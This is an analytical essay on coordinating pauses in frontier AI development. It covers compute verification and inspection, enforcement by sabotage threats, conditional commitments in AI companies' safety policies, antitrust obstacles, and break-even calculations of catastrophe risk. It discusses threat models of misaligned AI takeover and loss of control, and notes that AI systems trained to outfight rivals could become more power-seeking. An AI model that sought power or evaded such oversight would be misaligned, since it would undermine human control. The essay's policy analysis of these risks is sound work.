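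Inspectors do not need to check every record. Under the design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, operators commit to their records in advance, so that they cannot alter them later, and inspectors then test a random sample. If a forbidden training run left 400 false records and inspectors tested one record in every thousand, they would have a 33% chance of finding at least one, which is about what deterrence requires in Gan's game. Combining separate methods also raises the chance of detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 methods and groups them into six layers. Three independent methods that each had a 12% chance of exposing a cheat would together have a 32% chance. But a mismatch in the records could also be a technical fault, and a government that has to rule this out will have less time to respond.

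Much of the equipment does not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) specifies a device that would monitor all data entering and leaving a cluster, but nobody has built a demonstration version yet. *Introducing Plan A* puts the necessary technology one to two years away. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by Plan A's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track.

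*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that a slowdown need not wait for new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories, question the staff, and have read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes. With this access, inspectors could check compliance with fairly subtle rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access, so hosting them might be useful practice for companies. But evaluators invited by an American company would do little to reassure Beijing, which would want to send its own.

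Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to tell how dangerous an AI system is. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that there is no equivalent for detecting harmful AI behaviour in advance. A limit on chips or training runs is therefore easier to enforce than a rule that systems must be safe.

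Cost may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expected states to accept lower verification costs for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was then a fairly low priority, but noted that this might change. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion.

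### When inspection is itself a danger

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can endanger the country that provides it. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how its owner trains permitted ones, what the army uses them for and where the building is easiest to attack.

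Gan's price of monitoring covers only resources, so this danger would add to it. At the start of the pause, the countries would still accept the agreement if the price were as high as 47 instead of 27. They would therefore refuse it if the loss of security were worth more than about three quarters of the resource cost of monitoring. Inspection could also shorten the response window. If the follower learned enough from its inspectors to catch up with the leader, the two would become near-equal rivals, which are the hardest to hold to an agreement.

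Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies have few secrets left to protect. Employees change jobs and publish research, and a determined state can bribe staff or break into company networks. This answer is reasonable for trade secrets at today's level of security, but weaker for military uses of AI. It also becomes less convincing if companies follow the advice to protect their models better.

Harack and colleagues treat the conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. They propose that machines do most of the checking, so that each side learns little beyond whether the other complied. Scher and colleagues accept that verification may leak sensitive information, but think the danger of superintelligence is worse. The choice depends partly on timing, because human inspectors could start soon but would see a great deal, while the hardware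 that would protect secrets is still some years away. Countries could begin by inspecting commercial data centres and keep military work in separate buildings, though each would then have to trust the other not to train forbidden models in those buildings.

### Enforcement by threat

In Gan's game, the only punishment for cheating is that the victim resumes its own programme. A harsher punishment would reduce the monitoring required. If a country caught cheating ended up with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. The smallest workable window would fall from 6.9 to 4.4 months, and cooperation would last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. But the other country must be willing to carry out the punishment, and it will probably be worse off for doing so.

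The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also provides for sanctions and visa bans, and for disrupting a country's attempt to build superintelligence if these fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on disruption without requiring a treaty. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. If every major power expected this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would cost states less than a race and be more likely to protect them. Choussat and Khoja regard sabotage as a fallback if a country refuses or expels inspectors.

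Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time, but they see several dangers in it. Better defences could make sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving only missiles. A government might then risk nuclear war by striking a data centre where it wrongly believed a rival was training a forbidden system. Deterrence also works only if every government knows that the others regard such a project as intolerable. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This might help to prevent a mistaken strike, but the Chinese statement gave few details.

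The threat would also weaken over time. Bombs cannot destroy an algorithm, and as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to build dangerous systems without large data centres. In the meantime, governments might train their AI systems to outfight a rival's, which could make them more likely to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of war.

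The break-even formula can include this risk as a cost. If a threat of sabotage halved d from 40% to 20%, and the chance of answering a violation in time were 32%, the threshold for a joint restriction would fall from 11% to 5.6%. If the threat also created a 1% chance of a war costing 50 units, half as much as the catastrophe, that would add 0.5 to the cost and raise the threshold to 6.8%. If the chance of war were about 4.6%, the threat would not lower the threshold.

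## Making restraint conditional on others

If a laboratory stops first, others may not follow. It can avoid stopping alone by making a conditional commitment, a promise to accept a restriction only if others it names accept it too. Until they do, the laboratory continues its work, so the promise does not make it fall behind its competitors.

Suppose one of the four laboratories in the running example promises to stop if the other three sign the same promise. Let j be the chance that they do. If they sign, stopping costs the laboratory 1 unit and removes half the risk of losing 100. If they don't, it neither gains nor loses anything. So:

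expected net benefit = j × (50p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above the joint threshold of 2%, however small j is, though a smaller j makes the promise worth less.

In practice a promise costs something to make, since the laboratory has to pay lawyers, negotiate with its rivals and prepare for inspectors. If this costs k whether or not the others sign, the threshold is:

p* = (1 + k / j) / 50

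The table compares the promise with stopping first, assuming the same chance that the others join in either case.

| Chance that the others join | Threshold if the promise is free | Threshold if the promise costs 0.05 | Threshold for stopping first | Net benefit of a free promise if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2.2% | 5.5% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2% | 3% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 1% | 2% | 12% | 37% | 0.04 |

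Stopping first can still be better if it is much more persuasive than a promise. If p is 10% and there is a 10% chance that the others would sign, stopping first is better only if it gives at least a 35% chance that they will follow. If p is above 40%, stopping is worthwhile even if nobody follows, so waiting for signatures would waste time.

The condition protects the laboratory from rivals who refuse to join, but not from those who join and then cheat. If the probability of defection is 20% to 60%, the range suggested earlier for the United States and China, the threshold for a free promise would be 2.9% to 7.0%.

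### How many have to join

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett discusses why environmental treaties usually need a minimum number of members before they take effect. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would rather stay out. But with a minimum, the last country needed has to choose between a working treaty and none.

In the running example, suppose that p is 10%, that each laboratory counts the whole loss of 100, and that the agreement takes effect once three laboratories have signed. When three stop, they remove 15% of the risk, which is worth 1.5 to the fourth laboratory. The fourth could also win the 3 units of business they give up, for a total of 4.5. Joining would bring it only 4, so it stays out. Every laboratory would like to be the one that stays out, so each has a reason to delay signing. If the agreement needs all four signatures, a laboratory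 that stays out gets nothing, so it does better to sign.

This works only if the other three would really call off the agreement. Here they would, because if they stopped without the fourth, each would give up 2 to gain 1.5. But if leakage were 20% instead of 60%, each would gain 3, and they would go ahead anyway. Knowing this, the fourth could safely refuse, so it is harder to insist on a complete agreement when a partial one would work well.

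Laboratory experiments suggest that people insist more on everyone joining than this reasoning predicts. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players set up a body that would force its members to contribute to a common fund. Some groups would have profited even without full membership, but players were mostly unwilling to go ahead if others could free-ride. This reluctance makes a threat to call off an agreement more believable, but it also means one refusal can prevent a worthwhile agreement.

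People may refuse to contribute to a group effort because they fear their sacrifice will be useless or because they hope others will make it instead. Robyn Dawes and colleagues tested these reasons separately in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986). They gave each member of a seven-person group $5 and paid everyone a bonus if enough of them gave up the money. Refunding the money when too few people gave it up did little to raise the contribution rate. Making everyone contribute once enough had volunteered raised it much more. A conditional commitment works like the refund because it removes the fear of a useless sacrifice. But it leaves the temptation to let others make the sacrifice, unless the condition covers everyone who might be tempted. Students playing for a few dollars are a weak guide to how governments or AI companies behave.

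### What treaties have required

| Treaty | What had to happen before it took effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states ratify | In force after 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 members ratify, with two thirds of world consumption of the restricted chemicals | In force after 15 months |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 members ratify, including rich and formerly communist countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force after seven years |
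| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states ratify | Not in force |

The test ban's list covered every country that then had significant nuclear research or power reactors and had taken part in the negotiations. Any of them could keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. India objected to this condition during the negotiations and has never signed, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. At the end of 2023, the treaty lacked ratification from nine of the 44 listed countries, including Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification. The non-proliferation treaty also required ratification by particular states, but it named only three, and all three wanted the treaty.

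Kyoto's condition was more flexible because no single country was indispensable at the start. But after the United States pulled out in 2001, the remaining countries couldn't reach the 55% threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. A party whose signature completes an agreement can demand concessions. Meeting the condition also does not ensure that f is large, since Kyoto took effect without American participation and set no limits on China's emissions.

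The Montreal Protocol's condition was easier to meet. The treaty also banned trade in the restricted chemicals with countries outside it, which reduced the advantage of staying out. An AI agreement could similarly deny chips to countries that refused to join.

The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule would not work for AI, because the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in 2025 and could meet the threshold alone. If China had 15%, the threshold would have to be above 85% to require both countries. It would be simpler to name the two countries, but naming every country with a large data centre would repeat the mistake of the test ban treaty.

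The test ban's signatories built a worldwide network of about 300 monitoring stations without waiting for the treaty to take effect, and that network has detected North Korea's tests. Governments could likewise develop inspection methods for AI before anyone has agreed to stop. This would make the promise more expensive, but j would rise if doubts about verification had kept others from signing.

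### What AI companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides safety measures into those the company will take whatever its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will keep at least its current safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, publish reports on the risk from its models, and keep comprehensive logs of its AI development. The recommendations are more demanding. Once AI can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong case that even a team backed by a major state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone, but aims to follow them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

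Under the policy, joining may become cheaper as more developers join, because developers in a credible common regime would not have to guard their models against theft by one another and so could each spend less on security.

Until February 2026, Anthropic appeared to promise more. It said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this policy had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. The new policy instead starts with weaker safeguards than the old one and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs too, or if Anthropic has a clear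 lead.

Both policies are conditional, but when nobody knows what rivals are doing, the old one defaults to restraint and the new one to carrying on. This uncertainty will be common because companies conceal much of their work.

Anthropic says that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real problem, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. But they worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work, and should push harder for regulation if the problem is that no developer can act alone.

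The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause similar to Anthropic's old one. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

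These clauses mostly set out when a company may restrain itself less, whereas a treaty-style commitment would set out what rivals must do for the company to restrain itself more. Anthropic came closer to that on 4 June 2026, when it became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's essay as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest rivals verifiably did so. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. "We expect" is weaker than a promise, and the essay did not specify what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

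Anthropic has since taken another step without waiting for its rivals. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up. This is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development.

### Deciding when to pause and when to resume

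*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by GovAI researchers Alaga and Schuett, had already offered answers to some of Anthropic's open questions. It proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and stops publishing related research. The other developers are told and do the same. They resume only after someone has investigated the danger and the model has passed another test, which might be stricter than the one it failed.

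Tying a pause to a failed test can lower the threshold further. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model will fail the test, and 80% of the risk lies in those cases. A joint pause only in those cases has an expected cost of 0.25 and removes 40% of the risk, so the threshold falls from 2% to 0.6%. This assumes that the test detects the danger before the catastrophe.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to fail, which is perhaps the hardest part. An experiment in Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012) shows why this matters. Players could avoid a shared catastrophe by contributing enough money between them. Cooperation was much easier when they knew the amount needed, but collapsed when they knew only a range. A common test would at least give AI developers a definite point at which to stop, though they could still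 disagree about whether it was the right one.

Who runs the test also matters. A developer that tests its own model has a reason to pass it, while one that is behind might welcome a failure, because a pause would give it time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett therefore favour having a single outside auditor test all the developers' models, announce failures and decide when work can resume. But a company might hesitate to give one auditor a power that could cost it billions of dollars.

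The agreement also needs a rule for what happens when a party leaves. If the agreement lapses for everyone as soon as one party leaves, nobody has to hold back alone, but a minor developer could end the whole pause. It might be better to require all the signatures at the start, but afterwards let the agreement lapse only if the party that leaves could overtake the others. The others would need to know of its departure well before it could catch up.

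### Waiting for each other

Conditional promises can fail to produce any restraint. If each of four laboratories promises to stop once the other three have stopped, all four can keep their promises while continuing indefinitely. To avoid this, each must promise to stop once all four have *signed*, so that the last signature binds them all at once. Somebody also has to collect the signatures and set a deadline. The company policies provide for none of this, so three companies that would each match the others' restraint may never find out that the others would do the same.

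Even if a promise is well worded, nobody will sign it if everyone expects it to fail. But signing can be worthwhile even when the others are unlikely to sign. With p at 10% and a cost of 0.05, the chance that they will sign only has to be more than about 1%.

A company can also choose a condition it expects never to be met, which lets it appear willing to stop while giving up nothing. A promise with a 1% chance of taking effect removes, on average, 0.5% of the risk. If a company used such a promise to justify dropping a measure that would have removed 1%, the risk would go up. Williams and Freund similarly fear that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, might now weaken their commitments without publishing more about their risks.

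A company's sincerity is hard to judge from the condition alone, since an honest company might also think it useless to stop without China. Its actions are better evidence, because a company that wants the condition met has a reason to fund verification research, let inspectors in and say exactly which rivals it is waiting for.

### The antitrust obstacle

American companies may be unable to make such promises to each other legally. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under what lawyers call the rule of reason. But they normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop making products. Felstead compares the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

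| Version | Who decides on a pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The developers together, by contract | High |
| Shared auditor | An auditor with a separate contract with each developer | Easier to defend, but still significant |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

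Features such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a promise believable, but they are also the best proof that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but that a company's lawyers would still fear years of litigation and triple damages. If a laboratory in the running example saw a 30% chance of losing 10 units in such a case, its joint threshold would rise from 2% to 8%.

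On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later four subscribers filed the first lawsuit, suing Anthropic and the other three companies in California on behalf of paying customers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone, but that private agreements between companies are the wrong way to control it.

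Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that there was no need to wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and the decision to proceed as proof of intent. They will still have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives each favoured a slowdown. Even so, the case gives companies a reason to keep their conditions vague, although a conditional promise has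 to be precise to be useful.

Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill while it was being drafted, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). According to the September complaint, Congress has enacted no such exemption. Trump's administration has dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

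Their suspicion is reasonable, because a joint slowdown would also spare the leading companies from competing with each other. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an exemption, and one cites a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. They would prefer guidance from the antitrust agencies, including letters on whether the government would challenge a particular plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law leaves companies more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

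Guidance could make it safer to share test results or agree on an auditor. It would offer less protection for an agreement to pause, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not. Private plaintiffs brought the September case. A law that required a pause would largely remove this legal risk. Congress could write the condition into the law by imposing moderate limits on all American developers at once and stricter ones when China adopted the same limits.

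## Three cases worked through with numbers

The running example used round, mostly invented figures. This section applies the same formula to three proposed restrictions: a developer's 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research, a 12-month pause by the United States alone, and a 24-month pause by the United States and China under inspection.

A catastrophe is again a loss of 100 units, and the decision-maker counts all of it. In the tables, "favourable" inputs make the restriction easier to justify. In the last column, one input changes at a time while the others, including the follow-on probability (q) and the defection probability (d), stay at their central values.

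### A developer waits 14 days

Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic would automate nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later if it kept up its promised 14-day wait throughout takeoff. Anthropic would bear the whole delay, but the world would gain four weeks only if no rival were less than four weeks behind.

| Input | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable | Origin | Threshold if only this changes |
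|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the world if no rival follows | 28 days | 10 days | 3 days | Lifland's delay, cut short by an assumed lead | 2.8%–13% |
| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | 64% | 50% | 10% | Gan's scenario, then Bostrom's two rates | 4.3%–41% |
| Cost to the developer if no rival follows | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 28 days at 1, 2 or 4 units a year; the first two rates are from the running example | 3.4%–12% |
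| q | 50% | 20% | 0% | Assumed | 4.5%–8.2% |
| d | 20% | 40% | 60% | Range suggested for a US-China treaty | 5.9%–6.9% |

At the central rate, safety research halves the risk in a year, so ten days of research remove 1 − 0.5^(10/365), or 1.9%, of the risk. With a cost of 0.153, the threshold for waiting alone is 0.153 / 1.88 = 8.2%. If every rival followed, the world would gain all 28 days, which would remove 5.2% of the risk, and each developer's cost would fall to 0.077. A 20% chance of this lowers the threshold to 5.4%. If rivals that follow have a 40% chance of quietly abandoning the wait, the threshold rises to 6.3%.

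The speed of safety research matters most here, and nobody has measured it, as Gan points out. The value of q is also a guess. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, but a rival can approve of a slowdown without making the sacrifice that adopting the wait would require.

The central calculation may also overstate the benefit of waiting. If a developer with a ten-day lead loses four weeks, it ends up 18 days behind. If most of the danger comes from the leading developer, and the new leader's systems are 2% more dangerous, the benefit disappears.

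The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the wait is far too short. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. The calculation supports his view that the effect would be small. With q and d at their central values, the wait would lower a 20% chance of catastrophe to about 19.5%. It is still worth adopting at that level of danger because its downsides are so small.

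### The United States pauses alone for 12 months

Most of the values of f for the two longer pauses come from Gan's simulations. In these, a lone pause cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 29% (f = 0.64) if the first country to finish ends the danger, and from 99% to 94% (f = 0.05) if the danger lasts until both finish. These values need converting because a race in the simulations almost always ends in disaster, whereas the thresholds are a few percent.

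We can find f in a safer world by scaling down the cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p). On the assumption that the first finisher ends the danger, the pause cuts the hazard from 1.61 to 0.34, or by 79%. On the other assumption, it cuts the hazard from about 4.6 to 2.8, or by 39%. When p is small, the pause cuts the probability by almost the same percentage as the hazard, so f is about 0.79 or 0.39.

| Input | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable | Origin | Threshold if only this changes |
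|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f alone (f if China follows) | 0.79 (0.80) | 0.39 (0.50) | 0.075 (0.10) | Gan; Gan and the running example; Bostrom's slow rate, times America's 75% of computing power if alone | 2.5%–25% |
| Cost to the United States if alone | 1.5 | 2 | 10 | Assumed; running example; loss if a rival gains a lasting advantage | 3.8%–26% |
| q | 30% | 10% | 0% | Assumed, as the historical record is too thin | 4.5%–5.2% |
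| d | 20% | 40% | 60% | As above | 4.9%–5.1% |

The central threshold is 5.2% if China is certain not to pause, 4.8% if there is a 10% chance that it follows with its own pause, and 5.0% if it might then cheat. In the running example, a 10% chance of being followed halved the lone laboratory's threshold. The effect is smaller here because a lone pause already removes most of the risk that a joint pause of the same length would remove.

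The threshold is most sensitive to f, followed closely by the loss from falling behind. There are reasons to expect both to be worse than the central figures. China would probably catch up in closer to eight months than 12, so the United States would be behind for the last third of the pause. If American laboratories used their idle chips to serve customers instead of for safety research, f would be about 0.23 under the first-finisher assumption, and the threshold for pausing alone would be 9%.

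### Two powers pause for 24 months under inspection

| Input | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable | Origin | Threshold if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f if kept (f if broken) | 0.96 (0.79) | 0.66 (0.39) | 0.19 (0.075) | Gan on each assumption; Bostrom's slow rate over two years; lone-pause values if broken | 3.4%–21% |
| Cost of the delay to each party | 1.2 | 2 | 10 | Gan's completion dates; running example; 5 units a year | 4.1%–21% |
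| Extra loss to a party that is cheated | 1 | 2.6 | 6.4 | It answers 100%, 80% or 32% of violations in time | 4.4%–8.4% |
| d | 20% | 40% | 60% | As above | 4.2%–7.3% |

The favourable cost is below 2 because computing power builds up during a pause. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause in which the follower cheats throughout, the leader finishes at month 39.6 instead of month 18. The delay is therefore 21.6 months, or 60% of the pause's length. Applying the same percentage to a 24-month pause gives a cost of about 1.2.

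If both countries are certain to keep the agreement, the central threshold is 3.0%. With a 40% chance of defection, it rises to 5.6%. The calculation does not use q, because both countries are already taking part and nobody has to follow.

The result again depends most on f, followed closely by the losses from delay. The favourable and central figures are both based on a scenario in which a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts later hazard by 64%. Lifland does not think people are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Someone who agrees should choose an f nearer to 0.19.

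The defection probability could also be too low for a pause this long. In Gan's example, cooperation fails after month 18.9, five months before this pause would end, so the treaty would probably need to require equal safety research from both sides.

In the simulations, a 24-month pause that countries keep removes 92% of the risk if the first country to finish ends the danger (from 80% to 6.7%) and 20% if it does not (from 99% to 79%). The thresholds for justifying the pause would then be 2.2% and 9.9%. But the 20% figure applies only when catastrophe is nearly certain. With the hazards scaled down, the fraction of risk removed (f) is 0.96 or 0.66, and the thresholds are 2.1% and 3.0%. Whether the first country to finish can stop a catastrophe that starts abroad therefore matters a great deal for how safe the world is after a pause, but much less for whether the pause is worthwhile.

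### The thresholds compared

| Case | Favourable | Central | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, nobody follows | 1.0% | 8.2% | None |
| 14-day wait, with q | 1.0% | 5.4% | None |
| 14-day wait, with q and d | 1.0% | 6.3% | None |
| 12-month lone pause, nobody follows | 1.9% | 5.2% | None |
| 12-month lone pause, with q | 1.7% | 4.8% | None |
| 12-month lone pause, with q and d | 1.7% | 5.0% | None |
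| 24-month joint pause, certain to hold | 1.3% | 3.0% | 53% |
| 24-month joint pause, with d | 1.5% | 5.6% | None |

"None" means that no probability of catastrophe would justify the restriction. These columns set every input to the same extreme, so the true threshold is unlikely to be at either end.

With q and d included, the three restrictions have almost equal central thresholds, although they differ greatly in size. If p is 20%, the net benefit is about 0.3 units for the wait, 5.5 for the lone pause and 7.5 for the joint pause. Restrictions with the same threshold can therefore have very different net benefits once p is above it.

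The costs assumed in all three cases may be too high. Jones values a typical American's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption. If the catastrophe's loss of 100 units equals those 120 years, one unit is 1.2 years of national income, and a year's delay costs one unit only if AI would more than double income. If AI would raise income by 10%, a year's delay costs 0.08 units, and the threshold for a joint pause that is certain to hold falls from 3.0% to about 0.25%.

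Gan directly estimates one part of the cost, for a laboratory that spends 7.5 months purely on safety research and then develops at its usual full speed, reaching every milestone 7.5 months late. By then its computing power has grown, so it needs a smaller share for development and can divide the rest between safety research and customers. Its customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. Over the first two years alone, they lose about half the value, so the policy would look much more expensive to a politician facing an election in two years than to an economist who counted all five.

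### Published probabilities of catastrophe

| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The same, if government caps each company's risk | Slower takeoff | About 40% |
| Samotsvety Forecasting, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | 25% |
| Roussel and colleagues, 2026 | Loss of control by a state that races and wins | One race | 15%, as an assumption |
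| Surveys of AI researchers, median | Human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power | A century, or no limit | 5%–10% |

Gan cites all of these except the 15%. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after comparing several surveys. Median forecasts of extinction were around 5%, but the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31% in an older survey. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction. The 15% is therefore a judgement that falls between answers to different questions.

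Company leaders are less specific. Amodei writes in his November essay that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small", but he gives no number. He also doesn't say how large the risks would be with the wrong choices, which is closer to what p measures.

The median researcher's 5% to 10% lies on both sides of the central thresholds, and the other estimates are above them. But this comparison is valid only if the estimates and thresholds cover the same length of time. If Samotsvety's 25% were a constant risk from 2022 to 2100, the risk in any five years would be only 1.8%, too little to justify any of the three restrictions at central inputs. If nearly all of the risk fell within one short takeoff, and the pause came at its start, the full 25% would count and all three would be justified. A survey answer of 5% over a century becomes 0.3% over five years if the risk is constant.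 The risk usually isn't constant in these forecasts, because people who fear AI expect the danger to arrive with particular systems.

Forecasts also reflect the restrictions the forecaster expects, while p is the risk if nobody adopts the restriction in question. If someone puts the risk at 10%, having allowed for a 50% chance of a treaty that would halve the risk, their p is 10% / 0.75, or about 13%.

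The AI Futures Project's two figures give a rough check on f, since its government cap reduces the hazard by 63%, close to the 66% used for the joint pause. The check is not independent, because Gan fitted the model to those same judgements.

### Checking someone else's estimate

These mistakes are easy to make, and most of them can change the conclusion.

- **Counting the same cost twice.** The joint pause has a lower f when China cheats, which already covers the danger from China's systems. Charging the United States another 2 units for that danger whenever China cheats would raise the threshold from 5.6% to 7.1%.
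- **Using a joint f with a lone cost.** A developer that waits alone but credits itself with the full four-week delay to the world would calculate a threshold of 3.0% instead of 8.2%.
- **Mixing two baselines.** Gan's 79% after a joint pause belongs with the 99% for a race. Setting it against the 80% from the other assumption makes f about 0.01 and the pause appear useless.
- **Setting p and d independently.** A less dangerous race makes an agreement less valuable to both sides and therefore harder to sustain. When Gan lowers the risk from a race from 80% to 28%, cooperation at the original monitoring price lasts only until month 0.1, and at half that price until month 5.3. An estimate that changes p and leaves d alone needs a reason.
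- **Ignoring a negative f.** Check who takes the lead if the restrained party loses it, and how careful they are. If f is negative, a higher p strengthens the case against the restriction.
- **Comparing different events or periods.** A chance of extinction this century and a chance of losing control during one takeoff are not competing estimates of the same thing.
- **Claiming precision that the inputs cannot bear.** The 6.3% for the 14-day wait becomes 41% if safety research is slow, so its decimal place means nothing. "Probably between 3% and 40%" would be a fair summary of that calculation, and anyone who offers a much narrower range should be able to say how they know the speed of safety research.
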